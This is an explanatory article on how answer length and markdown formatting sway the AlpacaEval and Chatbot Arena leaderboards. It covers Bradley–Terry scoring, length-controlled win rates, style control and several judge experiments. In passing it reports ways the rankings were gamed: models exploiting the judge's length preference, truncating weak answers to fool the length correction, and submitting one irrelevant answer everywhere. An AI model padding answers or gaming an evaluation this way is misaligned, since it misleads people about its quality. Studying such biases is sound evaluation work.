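# Answer length and formatting in the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rankings

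## How the two leaderboards turn preferences into rankings

A chatbot leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models by the quality of their answers. Many requests, such as for a recipe or a cover letter, have no single right answer, so AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which both appeared in 2023, compare answers instead. Two models answer the same request, and a judge picks the answer it prefers. AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge (an "AI judge"), while Chatbot Arena relies on the people who use its website.

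In 2024 the makers of both leaderboards reported that longer answers tend to win, as do answers with headings, lists and other formatting. Both groups then offered corrected rankings, in which models changed places. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimated what a model's score would have been if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, recalculated its ranking with length and formatting held equal.

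The problem is often called "length bias," a term that covers three different claims. One is that longer answers win more often. Anyone with the verdicts can check this by counting how often the longer answer won in pairs with a clear difference in length.

Another claim is that length itself causes the wins. Counting how often longer answers win cannot establish this, because a stronger model might write answers that are both better and longer. Testing the claim requires an experiment that changes an answer's length but not its content or, if that isn't possible, a statistical analysis that controls for the other differences between the answers.

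People also claim that the wins are undeserved. Testing this claim requires evidence other than the disputed verdicts, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code in the answer, or an expert who checks the facts. Even if length causes many wins, those wins could still be deserved if the extra words told people something they needed.

### AlpacaEval

Xuechen Li, Tianyi Zhang, Yann Dubois and their colleagues at Stanford University released AlpacaEval in mid-2023 to check progress on their chatbot, Alpaca, quickly and without paying people to read the answers every time. A run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, according to the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software.

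The test uses a fixed set of 805 instructions, which the designers chose to resemble what people had typed into Alpaca's public demo. The model under test answers all of them. A second model, the baseline, has answered them already. For each instruction the software gives both answers to the AI judge, in random order so that neither gains from coming first. The judge returns a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, in per cent:

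win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

With only three instructions, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the win rate would be 60%. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself.

AlpacaEval 2.0, the current version, dates from January 2024 and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. The original version used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the baseline. Its judge, GPT-4, simply chose one answer or the other.

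The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length or style because, Dubois and colleagues explain, people had shown preferences similar to the judge's in the data the designers had analysed. According to the PyPI documentation, when one answer was more than 30 characters longer, the original judge preferred it 68% of the time and people 64%. When only one answer contained a list, the judge preferred it 69% of the time and people 61%. The designers did reword the judge's instructions to weaken its preference for length, and they advised against using judges that pick the longer answer more than about 70% of the time.

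The human figures come from a pool of 16 paid crowd workers, who gave four verdicts on each of about 650 pairs of answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of these workers 62% of the time, almost as often as a single worker agreed with the majority of the others (66%). The designers were uneasy about this, having noticed that the workers often favoured style over factual accuracy. They suspected that this preference came from how they had collected the verdicts and might not hold for people in general. The figures are good evidence that longer answers won more often with this judge and these workers, but they do not explain why.

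The decision not to correct for length mattered more once AlpacaEval became a public competition. The Stanford group's change notes on the code-hosting site GitHub, tatsu-lab's *Releases*, list many models that outside developers added to the leaderboard. For a small developer, this was a cheap way to show how its model compared with OpenAI's. A bias toward longer answers does little harm while a laboratory checks its own progress, but developers competing for rank can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues concluded that AI systems could do so to a significant degree, and in March 2024 the project made a length-controlled win rate its default.

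Development has since nearly stopped. piwheels' *alpaca-eval* (2024), a catalogue entry for the software, dates version 0.6.6 to December 2024. OpenTrain AI's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* page reports that, as of August 2026, the code had not changed for almost a year.

Researchers still use AlpacaEval, mostly to compare methods of training models on preferences. *LSC-DPO* (2026), an October paper on one such method, uses AlpacaEval 2.0 as a main evaluation and treats the length-controlled win rate as the primary figure, because this kind of training can make answers longer. Other researchers keep the 805 instructions but change the rest of the set-up. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses a newer judge, instructs it not to prefer an answer merely because it is longer, and compares each trained model with its own starting version. *Aligning Language Models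 with General Preferences* (2026), from November, also departs from the default set-up and warns that its figures are not comparable with the public leaderboard or with other papers. Two AlpacaEval scores from 2026 may therefore measure different things.

### Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in spring 2023 within the research collective LMSYS. The website moved to its own address in September 2024, which LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented as a way to give it more independence. In April 2025 the team formed a company and adopted the name LMArena, McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company shortened the name to Arena in January 2026, but research papers still commonly call it Chatbot Arena.

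*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how voting works on the site. A user types any request, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, hiding the models' names until the user votes. The user can vote for one model, declare a tie, say that both are bad, or keep chatting until one model seems better. The site filters out conversations that mention a model or its developer. By January 2024, it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

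No user compares all the models, so the site has to combine many separate contests into one table. It does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single strength score. The chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 50 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. The 400 comes from Elo ratings in chess, which the site used at first. Elo ratings change a little after every game, whereas the Bradley–Terry calculation fits all the votes together. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

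Suppose model A leads model B by 100 points. The expected odds in A's favour are 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning (1.78 divided by 2.78). Leaving ties aside, users would prefer model B in about 36 contests out of 100. A 20-point lead gives only a 53% chance of winning, but it can separate two models by several places in a crowded part of the table.

The scores also carry sampling error, because they rest on a limited number of votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it enters the table. Arena now publishes a rank beside each score, along with a "rank spread" that runs from the best to the worst place the model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the models' scores. If two models' spreads overlap, Arena treats them as tied.

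This basic calculation uses only the names of the two models and which one won. If users like long answers and a model writes long answers, that raises the model's strength score, which also reflects its accuracy, its tone and everything else that users noticed. Style control, which LMSYS introduced in August 2024, adds length and formatting to the calculation as separate terms.

The company has used the same technique to correct for influences that hardly anyone would defend. In 2026 it began to collect some votes in the middle of ordinary one-model chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left of the screen and models from the same developer as the one used earlier in the chat. The company added a term to the Bradley–Terry calculation for each influence. Length is a harder case because a longer answer is sometimes better, whereas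 an answer's position on the screen has no effect on its quality.

Developers had good reason to care about their place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. By early 2024 Chiang and colleagues described it as one of the most referenced in the field, and leading developers cited it widely. Developers can also test a model under an anonymous label before its release, and Arena (2025) counted more than 300 such tests by April 2025. In the same month the site disclosed that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model "customized" to "optimize for human preference". The site said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. The episode shows that a large developer thought it worth making a special version for voters, though it does not show that the model won votes through length or formatting.

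The site began as a chat ranking. In late 2026 it also ranks models on images, video, web search and programming, and since June 2026 on work they carry out as agents. The agent ranking uses behavioural signals, such as whether users download the files a model produces, as well as votes. The company also sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, a service that LMArena launched in September 2025. The text leaderboard continues, and the changelog records new models on it throughout October 2026.

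### Formatting, padding and fuller answers

Chatbots usually write their answers in markdown, which marks formatting with plain-text characters. Two asterisks on either side of a phrase make it bold, a hash sign at the start of a line makes it a heading, and a hyphen there makes it a list item. Chat websites normally convert these characters and display the result, while AlpacaEval's judge receives the characters as part of the text.

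The judge can evidently take notice of them all the same. The AlpacaEval documentation includes two answers to a question about how the US states got their names, with a verdict from a version of the judge that explains its choices. The explanation credits the winning answer with bold headings, and also with a wider range of examples and additional categories. The headings are formatting and the examples are content, and the verdict gives no way to tell how much each counted. (A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, either.)

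Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg and gets two answers. The short one is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." The long one contains the same sentence, but begins with a bold title, "The perfect boiled egg", and the remark that boiled eggs are a classic breakfast that people enjoy all over the world. It ends with advice: "Start timing when you lower the egg into boiling water, then cool it under the tap so that it stops cooking."

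The long answer has more than four times as many words. The title and the remark about breakfast are padding, because neither helps the user boil an egg. The advice at the end is useful, because someone who read only the short answer might start timing with the egg in cold water and get a runny egg.

Suppose the user votes for the long answer. If the user preferred it for its title and opening remark, padding raised the model's score, which now overstates the quality of its answers. Length is then a confounder for anyone who reads the score as a measure of quality. A confounder is linked to both the feature under study and the outcome, so it can make the feature look like a cause. If the user preferred the long answer for its advice, the extra length was part of a better answer, and a correction that removed the whole advantage of length would make the score understate the model's quality.

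Conversely, the useful advice is the confounder for a researcher who wants to know whether length wins votes, because the advice makes the answer longer and also makes people prefer it.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable "mediator", meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict through length without reflecting the quality of the answer. This description fits the remark about breakfast well but the advice about timing badly, and the leaderboard records the same vote in either case. To find out whether the remark won the vote, someone would have to cut it, leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and ask for the verdict again.

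## Experiments that change the answers shown to an AI judge

An AI judge makes that kind of test easy, because researchers can send it as many altered answers as they like.

### The same model, asked for more or less

Dubois and colleagues ran six models through AlpacaEval three times each. In one run the models answered as usual. In another they were told to answer "with as much detail as possible", and in the third to be as concise as they could while still giving all the necessary information. The baseline's answers and the judge stayed the same throughout.

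GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50% against its own ordinary answers, dropped to 22.9% when told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when told to give detail. With the same instructions, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 9.2% and 24.4%. Its usual score of 15.7% put it behind the open model Mixtral (18.3%), but the one-sentence instruction to give detail put it ahead.

This experiment is stronger evidence of a cause than a count of how often longer answers win. The same model wrote all three sets of answers, so the added instruction, rather than a difference in ability, must have caused the gap. The experiment shows that developers could raise a score by asking for more detail. However, a model asked for detail also adds examples, steps and warnings that its short answer lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the added content.

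Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of information. They pasted GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The judge preferred the single copy more often than not. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also did badly.

When the same researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to write to a set length, its win rate rose from 20.7% for answers of about 146 words to 71.2% for answers of about 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at about 913 words. They concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. But their measure of information tends to rise with length, so the tripled answers are better evidence for this conclusion than these win rates are. The tripled answers are limited evidence too, since a judge might mark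 down repetition whether or not it favors long answers.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted a score that a request for detail could not move so easily. To estimate the win rate at equal length, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values, to the judge's verdicts. The regression adds three terms into a total, z, and converts the total into a probability:

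P(judge prefers the tested model) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = model term + length term + instruction term

A total of zero gives 50%, and a negative total gives less. The model term represents the tested model's general strength compared with the baseline's. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others, and that models differ in how much this helps them. The length term is:

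length term = φ × tanh((length of model's answer − length of baseline's answer) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences in length, so the formula measures each difference against the usual variation. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the tenth hundred. The coefficient φ, which the researchers estimated separately for each model, sets how strongly length affects that model's chances of winning.

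The correction consists of setting the length term to zero, recalculating the probability for every instruction and taking the average:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of 1 / (1 + e^(−(model term + instruction term)))

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and an instruction term of zero. Its answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's and φ is 1, so the length term is tanh(−1), or −0.76. The total is −1.16, which gives a 24% chance of winning. Removing the length term raises the total to −0.4 and the chance to 40%. The model gains 16 points because the regression attributes that part of its deficit to short answers.

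The estimate of φ is again based on a correlation, this time across instructions, between how often a model wins and how long its answers are relative to the baseline's. If a model writes more about the subjects it knows best, the regression may attribute some of the effect of its knowledge to length, and the correction will then remove too much.

Dubois and colleagues also found that a developer could cheat by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters, because the regression would attribute the losses to shortness. GPT-4 answers altered this way had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected rate of 25.9%. The researchers therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

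With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% (concise) to 51.6% (detailed), while Claude 2.1's still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. Scores should vary somewhat even with a perfect correction, because an answer that leaves things out can be worse.

### Changes in the ranking

Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the March 2024 leaderboard. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters, and models with much shorter answers tended to rise in the ranking.

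| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version, "gpt4_0613") | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
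| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

The models that lost most were open models tuned on preferences. Dubois and colleagues took this as consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. The effect may also have been unintentional, since training on preferences tends to lengthen answers even when developers aren't aiming to raise a leaderboard score.

Longer answers explained only part of the improvement from preference training. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of an open model, TÜLU 2, before and after this training, which made the answers 39% to 45% longer. The largest version gained 8.3 points against AlpacaEval's usual baseline and 7.0 points against baseline answers similar in length to its own.

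To check the correction, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models that appeared on both. The correction raised the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

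This check is also partly circular, because Chatbot Arena's ranking came from human votes that nobody had yet adjusted for length. If its users reward padding too, closer agreement with them doesn't make a score a better measure of quality. The rise in agreement does support the narrower conclusion that the AI judge gave length more weight than the users did. If both had given it the same weight, removing its effect from only one of the rankings should have lowered the agreement.

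Hu and colleagues asked 25 people with expertise in language models to judge GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers against the AlpacaEval baseline. They gave the concise answers a win rate of 10.8% and the detailed ones 61.6%. For the same answers, the AI judge's raw win rates of 16.0% and 65.8% were closer to theirs than the length-controlled rates of 35.2% and 54.1%. The pattern was similar for answers from Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5.

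Both results can be right, because a correction can rank models more accurately and still misstate how people would react to particular answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers were the same length, whereas the 25 people judged the actual answers, and the concise ones probably contained less.

Equal length may not be the right standard. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, notes that a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and on what device. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 to obey word limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as they varied the limit, so the choice of length still affected the corrected score. They proposed stating a word limit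 in each instruction and counting any answer that exceeds it as a loss. GPT-4 Turbo broke such limits almost half the time.

The correction also doesn't address weaknesses unrelated to length. Other researchers obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. Nor does the correction adjust for formatting, although Dubois and colleagues noted that the regression could include more terms, such as one for lists.

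### Padding, and judges that prefer shorter answers

Later experiments came closer to changing length alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena and asked GPT-4o to lengthen an answer to each while changing "nothing" else. GPT-4o then shortened the longer answer, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people voted on each pair.

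People preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time. Reward models, which developers train on preference data to score answers, gave it the higher score 60.1% of the time. The verdicts of three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from people's, and length was one of the features with the largest differences.

Hu and colleagues, who found what looks like the opposite, got longer answers by asking for fuller coverage, while Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for more words. People seem to like fuller coverage but not extra words. However, the request for more words changed more than length. In one published example, "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training", and the long version also gained a recommended 30 minutes of exercise a day. Readers may have objected to the stiff prose more than to the number of words.

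Some AI judges dislike padding too. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers, most of them a short answer and an expanded version that was meant to add no facts. His score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the percentage in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +40 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash +24. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −4, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer at −12. (One of the paper's listed claims, that all five judges leaned toward concise answers, conflicts with these corrected figures.)

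A score of −12 is a margin of six pairs out of 50, so the evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter answers is weak. The score also changed with the prompt. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, Claude Sonnet 4 scored +6 and GPT-4o scored +26. In a separate test, he cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so penalising padding did not lead them to favour incomplete answers.

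*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with somewhat newer judges, including GPT-5-mini. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers made the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all came within 10% of a target length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

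The fall is hard to interpret on its own, because once lengths are nearly equal there is little left for a judge to prefer. With length equalised and no option to declare a tie, the judges reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, so many of these choices evidently had little to do with quality. The study included no human verdicts, so it can't show whether people would have favoured the longer summaries as strongly.

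Spoken answers have no visible headings or bold type, so they can be used to test for a length preference separately from formatting. In *AudioJudge* (2025), when two spoken answers had been rated as a tie and one was at least slightly longer, every AI judge leaned toward the longer one. On spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) puts the bias toward longer answers at 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. By those figures, people share most of the judges' preference, and it doesn't depend on markdown.

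### Longer answers with mistakes

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether length could make up for errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained deliberate mistakes. Wu and Aji corrected answers by hand where GPT-4 did not follow the request. Crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and an early Claude model then compared the answers, and Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings on the same 400-point scale that Chatbot Arena uses.

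| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Long, several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 Elo points above short, correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 65% of the time. In some cases it identified serious errors in the longer answer and still chose it. Part of this preference came from the instructions to the AI judges, which listed level of detail among the criteria.

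The crowd workers rated even long answers with major errors above short, correct ones, whereas both AI judges and the experts rated the short, correct answers higher. The experts showed the least preference for length, though they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. An AI judge that agrees with people may therefore share their mistakes, and that risk depends on which people are asked.

### The same content in markdown and in plain prose

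Soumik also tested formatting on 50 questions. He prepared each answer in both markdown and plain prose, with the same content, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. All five judges except GPT-4o strongly preferred markdown.

Two people judged 30 of the pairs with the formatting displayed and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The other four AI judges chose it more often than the people did: Llama 3.3 73% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%.

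The human figure is unreliable because it comes from only two people, one of them Soumik himself, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues, with 100 pairs and three votes on each, found a much smaller gap between models and people when they compared answers with and without list-like structure. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The two experiments used different answers and mostly different models, so they don't settle whether AI judges favor formatting more than people do.

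Soumik found that the judges' preference for markdown was generally strong for mathematics and factual questions and weak for creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference and GPT-4o favoured plain prose. He suggested that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, which would justify some of the judges' preference.

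## What statistical analysis of human votes shows

Chatbot Arena's users vote on whatever two models write, so few pairs of answers in the site's records differ only in length or formatting. LMSYS therefore turned to statistics. Its August 2024 blog post *Does style matter?*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, started from two oddities in the ranking. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience of using them suggested.

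### How style control works

LMSYS counted four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the words and fragments of words that language models process) and its numbers of markdown headings, bold passages and lists. For each vote, the software compares the two answers on each feature by dividing the difference by the sum:

feature difference = (a − b) / (a + b)

LMSYS compares the lengths of answers A and B with the formula (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are their token counts. Dividing by the sum makes the comparison proportional. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, the formula gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 20/60, or about 0.33. The length-controlled win rate, which LMSYS cited as a precedent, would treat these two gaps as equal because it uses the plain difference in length.

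The software then scales each result by its usual variation, as AlpacaEval's correction does, and adds all four to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = (strength of A − strength of B) + (γ₁ × length) + (γ₂ × lists) + (γ₃ × headings) + (γ₄ × bold)

The four γ values are the style coefficients. The software estimates them together with the strengths, but the adjusted ranking uses the strengths alone.

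The equation includes a separate strength for each model, so a model that is both better and wordier than its rivals does not by itself raise the length coefficient. The style coefficients depend mostly on variation from one request to the next. The length coefficient goes up if a model does better than usual against the same opponent when its answer is longer than usual.

All models share the same four coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model. A single developer can therefore do little to shift the coefficients through its own model's answers. However, sharing them requires assuming that extra length is associated with the same advantage for every model and every kind of request.

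### Length against markdown

LMSYS ran the calculation with all four features, with markdown alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two equally strong models format their answers alike but one answer is one standard deviation longer, z is 0.249 and the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning. A lead of about 43 points on the leaderboard gives the same chance. This advantage is modest in a single contest, but it can raise a model several places in the ranking. When the answers are equally long, one with one standard deviation more lists has just under a 51% chance of winning.

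LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that the effects of markdown were "second order". The length coefficient supports the first conclusion, since it hardly changes when the calculation includes markdown.

The markdown coefficients are much less steady. An answer that exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on all three markdown features has about a 55% chance of winning if the calculation leaves out length, and about 52% if it includes length. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so leaving out length attributes some of its effect to lists. When length is included, the calculation has to rely on pairs in which the longer answer doesn't have more lists, such as a long answer in plain paragraphs against a shorter one full of lists.

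Formatting may also make answers longer. A model that begins a list may add items it would have left out of a paragraph. If users like those items, the full calculation attributes the resulting advantage to length, although the list caused it. The coefficient of 0.031 therefore describes lists among equally long answers, while 0.111 also includes some of the effect of the length that comes with lists. Neither figure reliably estimates what would happen if a developer told a model to use more lists.

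### Models that changed places

Five models shared sixth place in the raw ranking. Style control spread them from fourth place to eighteenth.

| Model | Overall: raw | Length only | Markdown only | All four | Hard prompts: raw | Hard prompts: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
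| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially" once the calculation included style, but the model stayed sixth in the overall table. It rose only one place in the separate ranking for "hard prompts", the more demanding requests. The word "substantially" fits Claude 3 Opus's rise much better.

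A small coefficient can still affect a model's rank. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when the ranking was adjusted for length alone, and four more when it was adjusted for markdown as well. The size of a model's correction depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's answers differ from its opponents'. A model that uses unusually little markdown can rise several places from a small correction, especially where scores are close together.

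GPT-4o-mini fell and the Claude models rose, which is the direction that would explain both oddities. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because LMSYS was trying to explain those particular ranks. Testing the method would require evidence about models that did not prompt the analysis.

### Length that comes with quality

LMSYS warned that the study was observational, meaning that the researchers analysed existing votes and did not change the answers. Length may correlate with quality in ways that the calculation misses. In the post's example, a model that works through a reasoning question step by step writes more and is also more likely to get the answer right. If users vote for the correct answer, the calculation counts part of that success as an effect of length.

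Controlling for each model's strength does not remove this problem, because strength is an average over all requests, and the same model may explain its reasoning on one question and guess on another.

The coefficients are good evidence that Chatbot Arena's users voted for longer answers more often, even after allowing for which models wrote them. They are weaker evidence that length caused the wins, and they do not directly measure whether the wins were deserved.

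LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown. In such a trial, the site might show the same answer with its formatting to a random half of users and without it to the rest, so that any reliable difference in the votes would be an effect of the formatting. There is no sign that the trials took place. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, still called the site's analysis observational in April 2025, and Arena's changelog, which runs from July 2025 to October 2026, lists no such trial.

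### Tone and emoji

Chen, Chiang and their co-workers extended style control because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. They counted the emoji in each chatbot's responses and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to classify the tone into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". They added these features to the original four.

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, a neutral tone −0.026 and a negative tone −0.043. Emoji had almost no association with winning once the calculation included tone and formatting. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

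Tone overlaps with the older features, just as lists overlap with length. When Chen and colleagues kept only tone and emoji in the model, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, and that for a neutral tone fell from −0.026 to −0.046.

Chen and colleagues also counted wins directly, without adjusting for the models involved. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. The researchers suggested that some users had asked for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me", and preferred the chatbot that complied.

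This last result shows how hard it is to decide what counts as only style. If a user asks for an insult, the insult is the substance of the answer, and a warm tone may be part of what someone wants after a bad day. LMSYS had conceded in 2024 that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Each feature the company adds to the calculation changes what the adjusted ranking measures, and the votes can't show which features belong there.

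### Chatbot Arena's later use of style control

The link between style and winning has persisted. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, released in July 2025 with a set of 140,000 conversations, describes the style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time. The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, although developers released many new models in between. The original result is therefore unlikely to have been specific to the models on the site at the time. This stability doesn't show whether style itself wins votes, since the coefficients would be equally stable if better answers consistently tended to be longer.

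The style coefficients measured in ordinary chat don't apply to every kind of task. In August 2025 the company found that style had different effects on its search leaderboard, where models search the web. It made the ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation the default there again while it studied the matter. The changelog doesn't explain how the effects differed.

That changelog entry also implies that the search leaderboard had used adjusted scores by default. The text leaderboard probably did too by then, although the date of that change is uncertain. When LMArena announced its redesigned website in May 2025, it described style control as a feature but didn't call it the default. Arena has logged its changes of method since July 2025, and the log records no switch of the text ranking to adjusted scores or back. The company most likely made the switch before the log began and has kept it since.

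The September 2026 version of Arena's *FAQ* still lists style control among the uses of the Bradley–Terry model. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers who distrust the correction can check the uncorrected figures. They can also repeat the calculation on the votes the company has released, using the software described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which includes a worked example of the style-controlled ranking.

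### Votes on other platforms

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard called Showdown. Its users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison between that model's next answer and another model's. It hides which model wrote which answer until the user has chosen. About 89% of the users have a college degree, and their median age is 31.

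Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (Users could also call both answers good or both bad, so the figures need not add up to 100%.) These are simple counts, and 2,000 tokens is well over a thousand English words, so the shorter answer may often have left out something the user needed.

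Scale then fitted its own version of style control, which adjusted for length, markdown and the time each answer took to load. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often writes long answers, fell from first to fourth when Scale adjusted for length, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for markdown alone left Gemini 2.5 Pro first but raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. The version of o3 that Scale used did not consistently format its answers in markdown, so its low rank before adjustment was partly due to how Scale had connected to the model. With all three adjustments, o3 was ninth again.

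Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after the analysis controlled for length and markdown. Scale suggested that people might take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledged that some unmeasured difference between the answers could be responsible. For instance, some models reason privately before they reply, and more reasoning could produce both a longer wait and a better answer. The same kind of unmeasured difference could also account for part of the coefficient for length.

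Scale has a commercial interest in presenting its leaderboard as more reliable. Even so, its results make the association between length and winning more credible, because they come from a different website with different users and newer models. Scale did not alter the answers either, so its analysis has the same main weakness as the LMSYS one.

Longer answers do not win more often in every setting. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play characters in social situations, such as a meeting between two former colleagues whose careers have diverged, and instructed them to write dialogue of one to three sentences. At least three trained annotators judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The longer answer won only 51% of comparisons, and the median winner was 3 tokens longer than the loser.

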